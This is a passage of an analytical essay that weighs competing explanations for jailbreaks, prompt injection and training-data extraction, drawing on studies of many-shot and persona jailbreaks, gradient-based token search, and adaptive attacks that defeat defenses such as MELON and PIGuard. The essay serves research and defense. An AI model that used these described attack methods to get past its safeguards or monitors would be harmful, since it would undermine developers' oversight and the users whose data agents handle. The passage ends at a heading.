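The prompt is evidence about which component is producing the text. Suppose α is 0.001 and each sentence of the prompt is twice as probable under the ill-behaved component as under the well-behaved one.

| Sentences in the prompt | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds of the ill-behaved component | Its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
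| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.032 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.025 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 32.8 | 97.0% |

After ten sentences the odds are about even, and after fifteen the ill-behaved component has nearly all the weight. If more safety training cut α to one in a million, the attacker would need only about twenty sentences, instead of ten, to reach even odds.

The main theorem generalizes this. It scores behavior from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and makes three assumptions:

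- The model is a mixture of this kind, with α above zero.
- However long the text already is, the next sentence from the ill-behaved component favors that component by more than β on average, in log-likelihood.
- The ill-behaved component has an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

Then for any ε above zero, some prompt of this many sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε:

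(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

In the worked example, β is about log 2, so with ε at 0.1 the formula gives a little over 15 sentences. A system prompt that encourages good behavior makes the necessary attack longer but doesn't prevent it. Generating *n* replies and keeping the best doesn't prevent it either, since this adds only log *n* inside the brackets.

Any real model meets the assumption that it is a mixture, because any probability distribution can be written as a weighted sum of others. The assumption that the ill-behaved component stays bad after *every* prompt is hard to believe, given that five apologetic words made a base model mostly harmless. But the proof builds its attack from the ill-behaved component's own sentences, so bad behavior after prompts of that kind would probably be enough.

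The argument depends mostly on the assumption about β. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They trained one copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used the original as the well-behaved component. The two models continued to differ by roughly 20 units of log-likelihood per sentence. When the researchers gave the original model sentences from the bad copy, its behavior approached the copy's within about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. But the behaviors tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are matters of tone and opinion. A model that becomes disagreeable might still refuse to explain how to make a poisonous gas.

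The likelihood ratio is also harder to move in a labeled conversation than in plain text. A hostile message from a user is poor evidence that the assistant is ill-behaved, since well-behaved assistants receive hostile messages too. If both components assign the message about the same probability, the ratio stays near 1 whether the attacker sends one such message or twenty. The model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, which is why the theorem for conversations requires more text from the attacker.

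Many-shot jailbreaking gets around this difficulty by supplying evidence of how the assistant behaves. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asks a new one. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), the method worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. Schaeffer, a co-author of the study that introduced it, reports that additional training raised the number of examples an attacker needed but did not change the form of the relationship between the number of examples and the attack's success. Modifying the prompt before the model processed it worked better, and in one case cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. Both results fit the theory that the prompt determines which behavior appears.

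Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested the Bayesian part more directly in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They derived a curve for how the probability of a behavior should grow with the number of examples, then fitted it to the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction training had lowered the starting weight of unsafe behavior, but with enough examples the weight still rose until it leveled off near its maximum, which matches the mixture model.

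Three other curves without Bayesian assumptions fitted about as well. Across seven instruction-trained models, the Bayesian curve's average error was 0.163, while the others' ranged from 0.160 to 0.168. In small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian curve predicted best from the first 5% of the examples. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. Training the small models on pairs of preferred and rejected texts also changed both the starting weights and what the models had learned about each task. Whether post-training leaves the older behavior intact seems to depend partly on the method and amount of training.

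### Replacing the assistant with another character

Persona accounts treat the components as characters. Predicting a speech or a line of dialogue requires some model of the speaker, so according to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and makes it the default. On this account, a jailbreak might work by bringing out a different character, or by leading the model to treat the Assistant as a character who would comply.

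In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default inside three open models. They had the models play 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded the average internal activity during the replies. The recordings differed most along a range from fantastical characters to sober professional ones, with the default Assistant close to the professional end. The team then defined an axis from the average role to the Assistant. Adding activity along this axis made base models describe helpful professionals more often, which suggests that post-training built on a kind of character already present in them.

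They then used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a harmful persona. These drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. In two of the models, the researchers then raised activity along the axis to a typical value whenever it fell below that value. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

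Changing the proposed cause made the attacks less effective, which is better evidence than a correlation. About 40% of the harmful answers remained, however. Distance from the Assistant also doesn't fully explain harmful answers. A model playing an angel and a model playing a demon are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across roles in one of the experiments, the correlation between position on the axis and harmful answers to a later question was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52.

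*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model trained to have an evil persona. Jailbreaks that matched this persona strongly activated an internal "evil" direction, while failed direct requests barely did. But the paper compared successful attacks that used the persona with failed requests that didn't, so it can't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of whatever else accompanies a harmful answer.

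Many jailbreaks don't involve a persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined one internal feature that responds to jailbreak prompts. The feature distinguished persona jailbreaks from other kinds with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that persona jailbreaks share a mechanism, and also evidence that other jailbreaks use it less.

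Meaningless strings that turn a refusal into an answer are especially hard for the persona account to explain, because no character would have a reason to be persuaded by them. Marks and colleagues concede this difficulty and suggest that such a string exploits a bug in the model, which then simulates the Assistant badly. The persona account can explain why a reply continues once it has opened with agreement, but the string's effect on those first words needs another explanation.

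Trained behavior also appears where a strict version of the view predicts it won't. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document on making anthrax, with no conversation around it, and the model changed the subject every time. They also had it continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user asked for a probability puzzle or for help poisoning a city's water. The model wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, the base model typically showed no preference. Some trained behavior evidently extends well beyond the contexts of post-training, so the view has to be that trained behavior weakens with distance from those contexts, more quickly in some cases than in others.

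### How much of the three attacks this covers

A good deal of evidence from jailbreaks supports this view, including attacks that disguise requests, invent earlier exchanges or assign the model a persona. The view also helps explain the finding by Chang and colleagues that models sharing a pretraining run have very similar weaknesses, which would be expected if those weaknesses depend heavily on the pretrained model rather than on the behavior added later.

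This view accounts for training data extraction better than a theory about authority does. Unless post-training erases memorized text, a model should be able to produce that text when its assistant behavior lapses. In one known attack, an assistant asked to repeat a word many times eventually diverges and produces text like that in its pretraining data. Marks and colleagues interpret this as the Assistant persona breaking down. But Gemini 2.5 Pro recited much of *Harry Potter* when researchers simply asked it to continue, which a helpful assistant might well do. The view explains how memorized text gets past a safeguard, but extraction doesn't always involve a safeguard.

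Prompt injection is harder to explain this way. When the office assistant forwards files on a stranger's orders, it reads the email, chooses the right tool and carries out the instructions competently. It looks like a helpful assistant that has taken orders from the wrong person. Lu and colleagues found that bounded, practical tasks kept models near the Assistant end of the axis, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI made them drift away. Forwarding files is a bounded, practical task, so an injected agent may be fully in character, in which case restoring its character wouldn't help.

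A defender can reply that judging authority is itself a trained behavior. A base model has no developer or user to obey. Post-training teaches it not to treat a sentence in an email as an order, and that training may work less well on emails unlike those in the training data. This would be mismatched generalization again, except that the model fails to recognize an injection rather than failing to refuse a request. The reply is plausible, and some evidence for it is that models have been successfully trained to ignore instructions inside data.

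However, "displaced" means something different in the injection than in a typical jailbreak. On this view, a typical jailbreak suppresses the refusal learned in post-training, and an older ability reappears. In the injection, the model is still using instruction-following and tool skills that also came from post-training. One trained behavior has failed while others continue to work, and no older behavior needs to have returned.

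The reply also risks making the view impossible to refute, because any successful attack can be taken to show that the trained behavior was weak in that context. To make the view testable, its defenders have to measure the weakness before the attack, perhaps by how far an email differs from those in the training data, and then predict which emails will succeed. Even if the predictions were accurate, they might not lead to a common remedy. If each behavior is strongest near its own training examples, then training a model to refuse disguised requests for poison won't necessarily make it better at ignoring instructions in a stranger's email.

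More specific versions of this view do rule out some results. In the mixture model, weight shifts between components only as fast as the evidence allows. If the ill-behaved component starts with a weight α of 0.001, a single injected sentence could bring it to even odds only if the sentence were about a thousand times as probable under that component as under the well-behaved one. Researchers could test the persona account by using the method of Lu and colleagues to hold a model near the Assistant end of the axis. If displacement of the Assistant is the common cause, this should make persona jailbreaks, repeated-word extraction and injected emails all less successful. If the emails worked as well as before, the persona account would explain at most the other two.

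## The view that all three are adversarial inputs to a neural network

A third unifying account starts from meaningless strings that turn a refusal into an answer, which are hard to explain with the persona account. On this third account, a language model is a function learned from examples. It behaves well on inputs like those examples, but among the vast number of other possible inputs, some make it do almost anything. Jailbreaks, injections and extraction prompts are all such inputs, and an attacker only needs a good way to search for them.

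### Pictures that fool a classifier

The idea comes from image recognition. An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a label, such as "cat". By 2014, researchers had found that they could alter a picture very slightly and make a classifier give it almost any label they chose. They called such inputs adversarial examples.

The attacker uses nearly the same calculation that trains the network. In training, a developer computes how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and adjusts the pixels.

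Tiny changes to an image can be enough to mislead a classifier because their effects add up across many pixels. A simple classifier might compute its score for "dog" as a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, though no pixel has visibly changed. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. High accuracy on ordinary photographs, whose imperfections nobody chose, is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier will handle changes that someone found by search.

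### From pixels to tokens

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to chat models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. They described two attackers, a malicious user who jailbreaks the model and a malicious third party who injects instructions. They wrote that either attacker's goal could be to obtain dangerous instructions or private training data. Their framework therefore includes all three attacks, although in their experiments they only tried to make models produce toxic language.

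The attacks mostly failed on text. With 30 tokens to choose, the best search method of the time made Vicuna, a safety-trained chat model, produce the target words in at most 8% of cases. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the search was weak, the researchers built a test with known solutions. They used brute force to find short inputs that made an older model, GPT-2, output a particular rare token, then checked whether the search methods could find any input that did the same. The better method failed nearly 90% of the time, so its failure on Vicuna was no evidence that Vicuna was safe.

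Images were much easier to attack than text, because an attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but has to swap one token for another. Altered images produced the toxic output every time on several open models that accept images. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would work as well with text alone.

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, had a better search. It uses the gradient calculation to suggest token swaps, tries many of them and keeps the best. They ran it mainly on Llama-2-7B chat, a small open model with extensive safety training. Each attack solves the same problem, which is to find the string *x*, from a permitted set of tokens, that minimizes the average of

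*L*(text before + *x* + text after + target)

over a range of conversations. *L* is a loss, usually one that is low when the model gives the target a high probability. To switch from one kind of attack to another, the researchers mostly just changed the target.

One string of 256 tokens made the model output a fixed series of random digits every time, although the probability of that output was normally zero. Another made a car dealer's chatbot promise a refund in every trial, against its instructions. A third raised the average reply length from 128 tokens to 6,019. Longer targets generally needed longer attack strings, which broadly fits Wolf and colleagues' theorem. Geiping and colleagues concluded that free text input allows almost any outcome and that there might be no fix.

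Geiping and colleagues' "extraction" attacks targeted the system prompt and other text in the current input, not training data. One string made the model repeat its system prompt with a success rate of 90.4%, even for prompts that they had not used in the search. As the experiment with digits shows, an attacker who searches for a string that produces a particular text must already have that text. To steal unknown text from the weights, the attacker would need a string that worked for many memorized passages, as this one worked for many system prompts, and they did not look for one.

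### Twelve defenses and an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the search argument. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using ample computing power and a method adapted to each defense. For most of these defenses, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

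All the attacks repeat a loop of proposing candidate inputs, scoring them, and using the promising ones to propose better ones. The methods fall into four families. Gradient methods work like the search Geiping and colleagues used. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model proposes inputs and its weights change to favor those that score well. In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts. The fourth family relies on human attackers, here more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

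The defenses also came in four kinds: special prompts, additional training, separate filters, and tests that rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The table gives results for three of them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads text that an attacker has tampered with. The static attack uses a fixed template, while the adaptive attack uses evolutionary search with up to 800 tries per scenario.

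| Defense | Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks in the prompt which text to trust | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| PIGuard | A small classifier looks for injections | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON | A second run without the user's task shows which actions the injected text caused | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

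Static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injections, but a search-based attack raised the rate to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every request in a standard set of harmful requests when the attacker used reinforcement learning.

The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarize, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no description of MELON. When given one, the model adapted by writing injections that applied only if the agent was *not* summarizing, and success rose to 95%.

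Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and PIGuard, each prevented a good share of the attacks on GPT-5 Mini. But PIGuard also cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people because it combines the successes of many people but counts only a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

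### A year of follow-ups

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison took these results as a reason to doubt that reliable defenses would come soon. Research in 2026 has mostly confirmed that static tests overstate how well defenses work, though not always by as much. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses for a small open model. When only the most successful attack of each type on each defense was counted, average success was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

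One jailbreak detector, described in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has held up better. It records which harmless prompts a given prompt most resembles at each layer of the model, and it still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna. The same paper showed that an adaptive attack could cut an earlier detector's detection rate almost to zero. The 85% result is a partial counterexample, but the detector's designers ran the test, and many of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their designers' tests.

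A failed attack can be hard to interpret, as it was for Vicuna in 2023. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defense against which an adaptive attack mostly failed, because every attempt scored zero and the search had nothing to improve on. The paper does not count the attack's failure as robustness.

The most informative follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), used 16 AI agents that searched together for prompt injections, sharing notes and their best attempts. The agents tried to make a target model take a harmless action irrelevant to its task, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Because the action was harmless, the model couldn't resist just by recognizing danger.

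With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker and up to 320 tries, the search failed in 66% of scenarios when Argon was also the target. It failed in only 1% against each of three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. The researchers had switched off Gemini's external defenses. Within the first 150 tries, Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios, while three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against it. So a model's resistance depends partly on which model is attacking. Resistance also varies enormously between target models, and the claim that every neural network has adversarial inputs can't explain that variation on its own.

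### What a shared search method proves

If one search procedure breaks many defenses, they are all vulnerable to search, but perhaps for different reasons. In the same way, a burglar who tries every door and window will get into many houses, through an unlocked door in one and a broken latch in another.

The inputs that Nasr and colleagues found suggest that the reasons do differ. Against a prompt designed to stop jailbreaks, reinforcement learning produced a harmful request presented as material for a spy thriller. Against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions apart from data, the same method succeeded in every case, mostly by imitating system messages. The authority view predicts the fake system messages but explains much less about the thriller request, which isn't presented as coming from anyone but the user. The search seems to have rediscovered weaknesses that narrower theories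 already describe. Even the gibberish in the earlier work by Geiping and colleagues often contained pieces resembling role markers, or brackets left open for the model to close as if it were still reading the user's message. They called this "role hacking", though they saw no evidence that an attack needed it.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) similarly found that the same search exposed different weaknesses in different models. Commands that pretended to come from an administrator often worked at once on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. GPT-5 mostly ignored them, and the few injections that succeeded against it fitted in with the user's task.

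Their results also weaken the comparison with images, where gradients make attacks easy. On Qwen3-4B, a search that wrote plain sentences succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the gradient method. When the researchers replaced the tokens selected using the gradient with random ones, the attack worked about as well. Strings tuned on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5.

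Many successful attacks are ordinary persuasive sentences, unlike the original adversarial examples. The altered cat still looks like a cat to a person, but a calendar note saying that the guest list is out of date and that a certain address will supply the current one might fool a human secretary. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) hijacked defended web agents about 92% of the time on average, using pop-ups with everyday notices, such as a request to sign in again, without altering individual pixels. Carlini and colleagues had kept such "social engineering" separate from the optimized inputs they studied. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing these defenses has more in common with computer security, where experts tailor attacks by hand, than with research on adversarial examples.

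The evidence is also uneven across the three attacks. Of the 12 defenses, Nasr and colleagues tested ten against injection, two against jailbreaks and none against training data extraction. Kurakin and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, call jailbreaks and injections "fundamentally different problems", though they grant that some attacks and defenses are similar.

Extraction fits this account worst. An adversarial example is an unusual input that produces a wrong output. In the usual extraction test, the model receives a familiar input, the opening of a passage from its training data, and produces the continuation that pretraining rewarded. Ahmed and colleagues needed a search to extract *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but only to get past a refusal. They needed no search for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

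### Explaining why patches fail

Proponents of the view can make a more modest claim, that *defenses* fail for a common reason even if the attacks work in different ways. Nasr and colleagues point out that across machine learning, researchers have published defenses that others then broke with stronger attacks. Their examples include two areas closely related to training data extraction: unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, and defenses against membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. In each case, the defender relies on what a model learned from a limited set of examples, and the attacker can try cases outside that set.

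Neither of the other accounts provides this explanation. It applies to filters as well as refusals, because a filter is usually another neural network. It also suggests why, in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a check in ordinary program code withstood 15,000 attacks when every defense that relied on the model failed.

The explanation still needs a measure that differs from model to model, such as the number of tries a search takes to succeed. In the scenarios where the evolutionary search succeeded against undefended models, it typically needed 13 tries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini. If training a model against injections also increased the number of tries needed to jailbreak it and to extract a book it refuses to reproduce, that would be evidence of a shared weakness.

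Experience with images suggests that training against one kind of attack may not protect against others. Nasr and colleagues note that only one kind of training has made image classifiers meaningfully robust. It searches for new attacks throughout training and protects against the kinds included in that search. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar approach for text, in which OpenAI used an attacking model, trained through self-play, to make GPT-5.6 highly robust to prompt injection and some other attacks. OpenAI trained the attacker less on jailbreaks that violate content policy, and plans to add more of them. That plan makes sense if resistance has to be trained separately for each kind of attack, even when the search method is the same.

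## The view that these are separate failures

If developers have to train resistance to each kind of attack separately, the attacks may have separate causes. A prompt injection can succeed even when no safety rule applies, and a jailbreak doesn't require text from a third party. Models also reproduce training data before they have been trained to refuse requests or to prioritize some sources of instructions over others.

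### Where trusted and untrusted text meet

Willison, who named prompt injection, later found people using the term for jailbreaks. His *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model. If an application doesn't join trusted and untrusted text, an attack on it isn't prompt injection, however the attack is worded.

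In the office example, whoever connected the assistant to the mailbox created the opening for the stranger's email, and the employee and the company suffer the harm. With the poisonous gas request, the employee is trying to get around the model developer's policy, and the request would be the same jailbreak if the employee typed it into the model with no mailbox connected.

Willison therefore warns that a filter trained on known jailbreaks might catch a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story, yet let through a request to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. The second request contains nothing objectionable, and the user might make it themselves on another day.

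Injection can happen without an attacker. In June 2024, Willison described a demonstration chatbot that answered a question about the meaning of life as a witty gerbil. Its builder had given it the documentation for one of Willison's programs, and the release notes included a sample prompt telling a model to play a gerbil. An OpenAI employee described a similar problem with an audio model. When told to read aloud a question about the capital of Italy, it would often answer "Rome" instead. Safety training would not be expected to prevent either mistake, because neither output is harmful.

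The security company ARMO distinguishes jailbreaks from injections by imagining the same attack on a model without safety training. Such a model would answer without a jailbreak, but an injection would still have to reach it inside an email or some other document. ARMO applies the test to a support ticket that contains both a role-play preamble, which is the jailbreak, and an instruction to look something up in a customer table, which is the injection.

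ARMO goes too far in adding that the injection would be exactly as hard without safety training. Safety training can help a model resist an injected instruction that looks dangerous, which is why Kurakin and colleagues used harmless actions in their tests. ARMO's other test, whether the harm lies in the model's text or in something the system did with it, works less well. An injection that makes an assistant summarize a contract falsely does its harm through text, and a jailbroken agent can do harm through its actions.

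Willison's argument about stakes is also out of date. In 2024, he thought the most common risk from jailbreaks was an embarrassing screenshot. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models off for all customers. Anthropic understood that the reason was a reported jailbreak of Fable. Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Willison quotes. She said Fable refused to review insecure code for security issues but complied when asked to fix the code, which she described as "the model working as intended".

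That episode undermines the claim that jailbreaks have low stakes, but it supports the distinction. Whether anyone had jailbroken Fable depended on what its policy should forbid, and informed people disagreed about that. It would be much harder to argue that an assistant was working as intended when it sent an employee's files to a stranger.

### How OWASP and NIST group the attacks

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, groups the attacks differently. In its 2025 list, quoted in FireTail's *Prompt Injection* (2025), OWASP writes that "Jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection". Its definition of prompt injection, in the entry *LLM01:2025*, covers any case in which a prompt changes a model's behavior or output in unintended ways, so it includes every successful jailbreak.

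In the same entry, however, OWASP recommends different remedies for the two attacks. It says developers can build safeguards against injection into the system prompt and input handling, while preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. So although OWASP puts both attacks under one name, it gives much the same practical advice as someone who thought them distinct.

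SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list (OWASP, 2026). Sensitive information disclosure, the nearest heading to training data extraction, is a separate entry in second place.

NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker controls and wants. In a direct prompting attack, "the attacker is the primary user of the system". This class includes jailbreaks whose goal is misuse and training data extraction, whose goal is to invade privacy. Indirect prompt injection is a separate class because it comes from "a third party", who alters something the model will read. This exploits the fact that the model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

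Willison complained that an earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition is closer to Willison's view. It reserves "direct prompt injection" for attacks in which the user's instructions come after more trusted ones, such as a system prompt, although it uses the term more loosely in its advice on defenses.

| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Jailbreak | Indirect injection | Training data extraction |
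|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Whether an application joins trusted and untrusted text | Separate from injection | Prompt injection | Not covered |
| OWASP, 2025 | Unintended effect of a prompt | A form of prompt injection | Prompt injection | Nearest heading is sensitive information disclosure |
| NIST, 2025 | Attacker's position and goal | Direct prompting, for misuse | Its own class | Direct prompting, against privacy |

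### Labels and causes

Most of this dispute is about labels. The three schemes sort attacks by features visible from outside the model, so they can't contradict one another about what goes wrong inside it. For example, ARMO counts a revealed system prompt among the harms of jailbreaks, while NIST lists prompt extraction as a privacy attack. Both labels describe the same request from the employee and the same reply from the assistant.

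People can also change their minds without learning anything new about models. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how a discussion on X convinced its author that the two are different. In that discussion, Willison and others debated whether an attack that used invisible text counted as prompt injection.

In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) calls the joining of trusted instructions and untrusted input the root cause of prompt injection. If he is right, an application that never joins them can't suffer an injection, but its users can still try to jailbreak the model. This difference gives developers options against injection that they don't have against jailbreaks, such as keeping strangers' emails away from an assistant that can send messages.

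The difference is less clear when the user is the attacker. By Willison's definitions, talking the office assistant into giving legal advice is an injection if the rule against it is in the system prompt, but a jailbreak if the developer trained the rule into the weights. Willison acknowledges this overlap. ChatGPT's rules for generating images, for example, were in a system prompt, so users could sometimes jailbreak it through injection. The label depends on where the developer put the rule. A prompt is easier to repair than a trained model, but the model may or may not go wrong differently in the two cases.

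Separate preconditions also don't rule out a shared mechanism. Poor eyesight might cause a driver to miss a stop sign on one road and a pedestrian on another, even though the two accidents require different conditions. The gerbil and the poisonous gas recipe could similarly both result from one weakness in how a model processes its input. Willison shows that the two attacks depend on different situations, but researchers can determine whether they exploit the same weakness only by taking measurements inside models.

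### How a model comes to store a text

Training data extraction makes a stronger case for separation, because its cause arises earlier. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer's software then computes a penalty from the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

penalty = −log *p*

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty. General knowledge is enough to predict much of the text, since grammar and common sense narrow down how most sentences continue, but it can't predict a stranger's phone number. A model that has learned only that ten digits come next will give each correct digit a probability of about 1/10, for a penalty of 2.3 per digit and 23 for the whole number. It can reduce that penalty only by storing the number, so training rewards memorization in the same way it rewards learning grammar.

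Researchers can test this by planting secrets. NIST credits Nicholas Carlini and others with the first practical demonstration in language models that generate text. They inserted "canaries", made-up strings that are easy to recognize, into the training data and measured how strongly the model favored them over alternatives. Their measure is called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

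Among a million possible six-digit codes, a planted code that the model ranks as the most likely has an exposure of about 20, and one in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1. The code is random, so a general grasp of language can't explain a high exposure.

Memorization may also be useful. NIST cites a result by Vitaly Feldman that some learning problems require a model to memorize individual training labels to achieve near-optimal accuracy on new examples. Real data include many rare cases, and a model may see only one example of each. An odd example could be a mistake or the only example of a kind that will come up again. Because the model has no way to distinguish the two, memorizing the example gives better accuracy on average. Other researchers have constructed a next-symbol prediction task that also requires memorization for high accuracy. Neither result implies that a good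 language model must memorize a novel word for word, but both suggest that memorization is partly a product of successful learning, and not simply a defect that better training would remove.

### Measuring what a model has memorized

The usual definition comes from Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if two conditions hold:

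- The training data contain a passage of *k* tokens, *p*, followed directly by *s*.
- Given *p*, the model outputs *s* exactly when it chooses the most probable token at each step.

In the standard test, *p* and *s* are both 50 tokens long. The researchers varied the length of *p* and tested base models from the GPT-Neo family with up to 6 billion parameters. The models' training data was the Pile, a public text collection, so anyone could check an output against the original.

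The share of extractable passages grew with model size, repetition in the training data, and prompt length. Each tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data but often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

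These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately included many repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the whole Pile. To check that the models weren't just guessing well, they gave the same test to a version of GPT-2 trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

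None of the three factors is related to who is giving orders or what the model refuses to do. A longer prompt also helps in many-shot jailbreaking, but apparently for a different reason. The added text there is evidence of how the assistant behaves, while in extraction it helps to identify one passage among billions.

The test assumes the tester already has the opening of the passage, which a real attacker might not. NIST describes the general pattern as "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". A jailbreaker, by contrast, doesn't need to know any part of the recipe. But attackers can also extract training data without already having it. NIST describes an attack on GPT-2, itself a base model, in which researchers prompted the model with many different openings, then used membership inference to pick out the outputs that probably came from its training data.

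### Books from models with no rules to break

Checking for one exact output misses passages that a model would produce only some of the time. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured the probability instead. With the weights in hand, they didn't need to generate anything. They cut books into overlapping 100-token passages, gave a model the first half of each, and multiplied the probabilities that it assigned to the 50 correct tokens in turn:

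*q* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Someone who sampled *n* continuations would then see the exact passage at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A *q* of 0.5 is a demanding standard, because the model has to give the correct token an average probability of about 98.6% across 50 tokens. Even a *q* of 0.001 is strong evidence of memorization, because a model that merely predicted English well, and gave each correct token a probability of 30%, would produce the passage about once in 10²⁶ attempts. With a *q* of 0.001, about 2,300 attempts give a 90% chance of producing the passage at least once.

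By the stricter standard, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, had memorized about 42% of the first *Harry Potter* novel. When the researchers gave it the first line of the opening chapter to continue, it generated nearly the whole book almost word for word. Even the largest models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books tested. The amount also varied greatly between models, and an earlier Llama model of similar size had memorized only about 4% of the first *Harry Potter* novel.

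These were base models, with no refusals to overcome and no ranked roles to violate, so extraction looks very different from the other two failures. Unlike a jailbroken assistant, which departs from its training, a base model that recites a novel is following its training closely.

Developers can also reduce memorization before an assistant exists, for example by removing duplicate passages from the training data. If they removed *Harry Potter* altogether, the employee could no longer extract it. But the employee could still try to jailbreak the assistant to get the poisonous gas recipe, and the stranger's email would work as well as before.

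### Does the base model prove too much?

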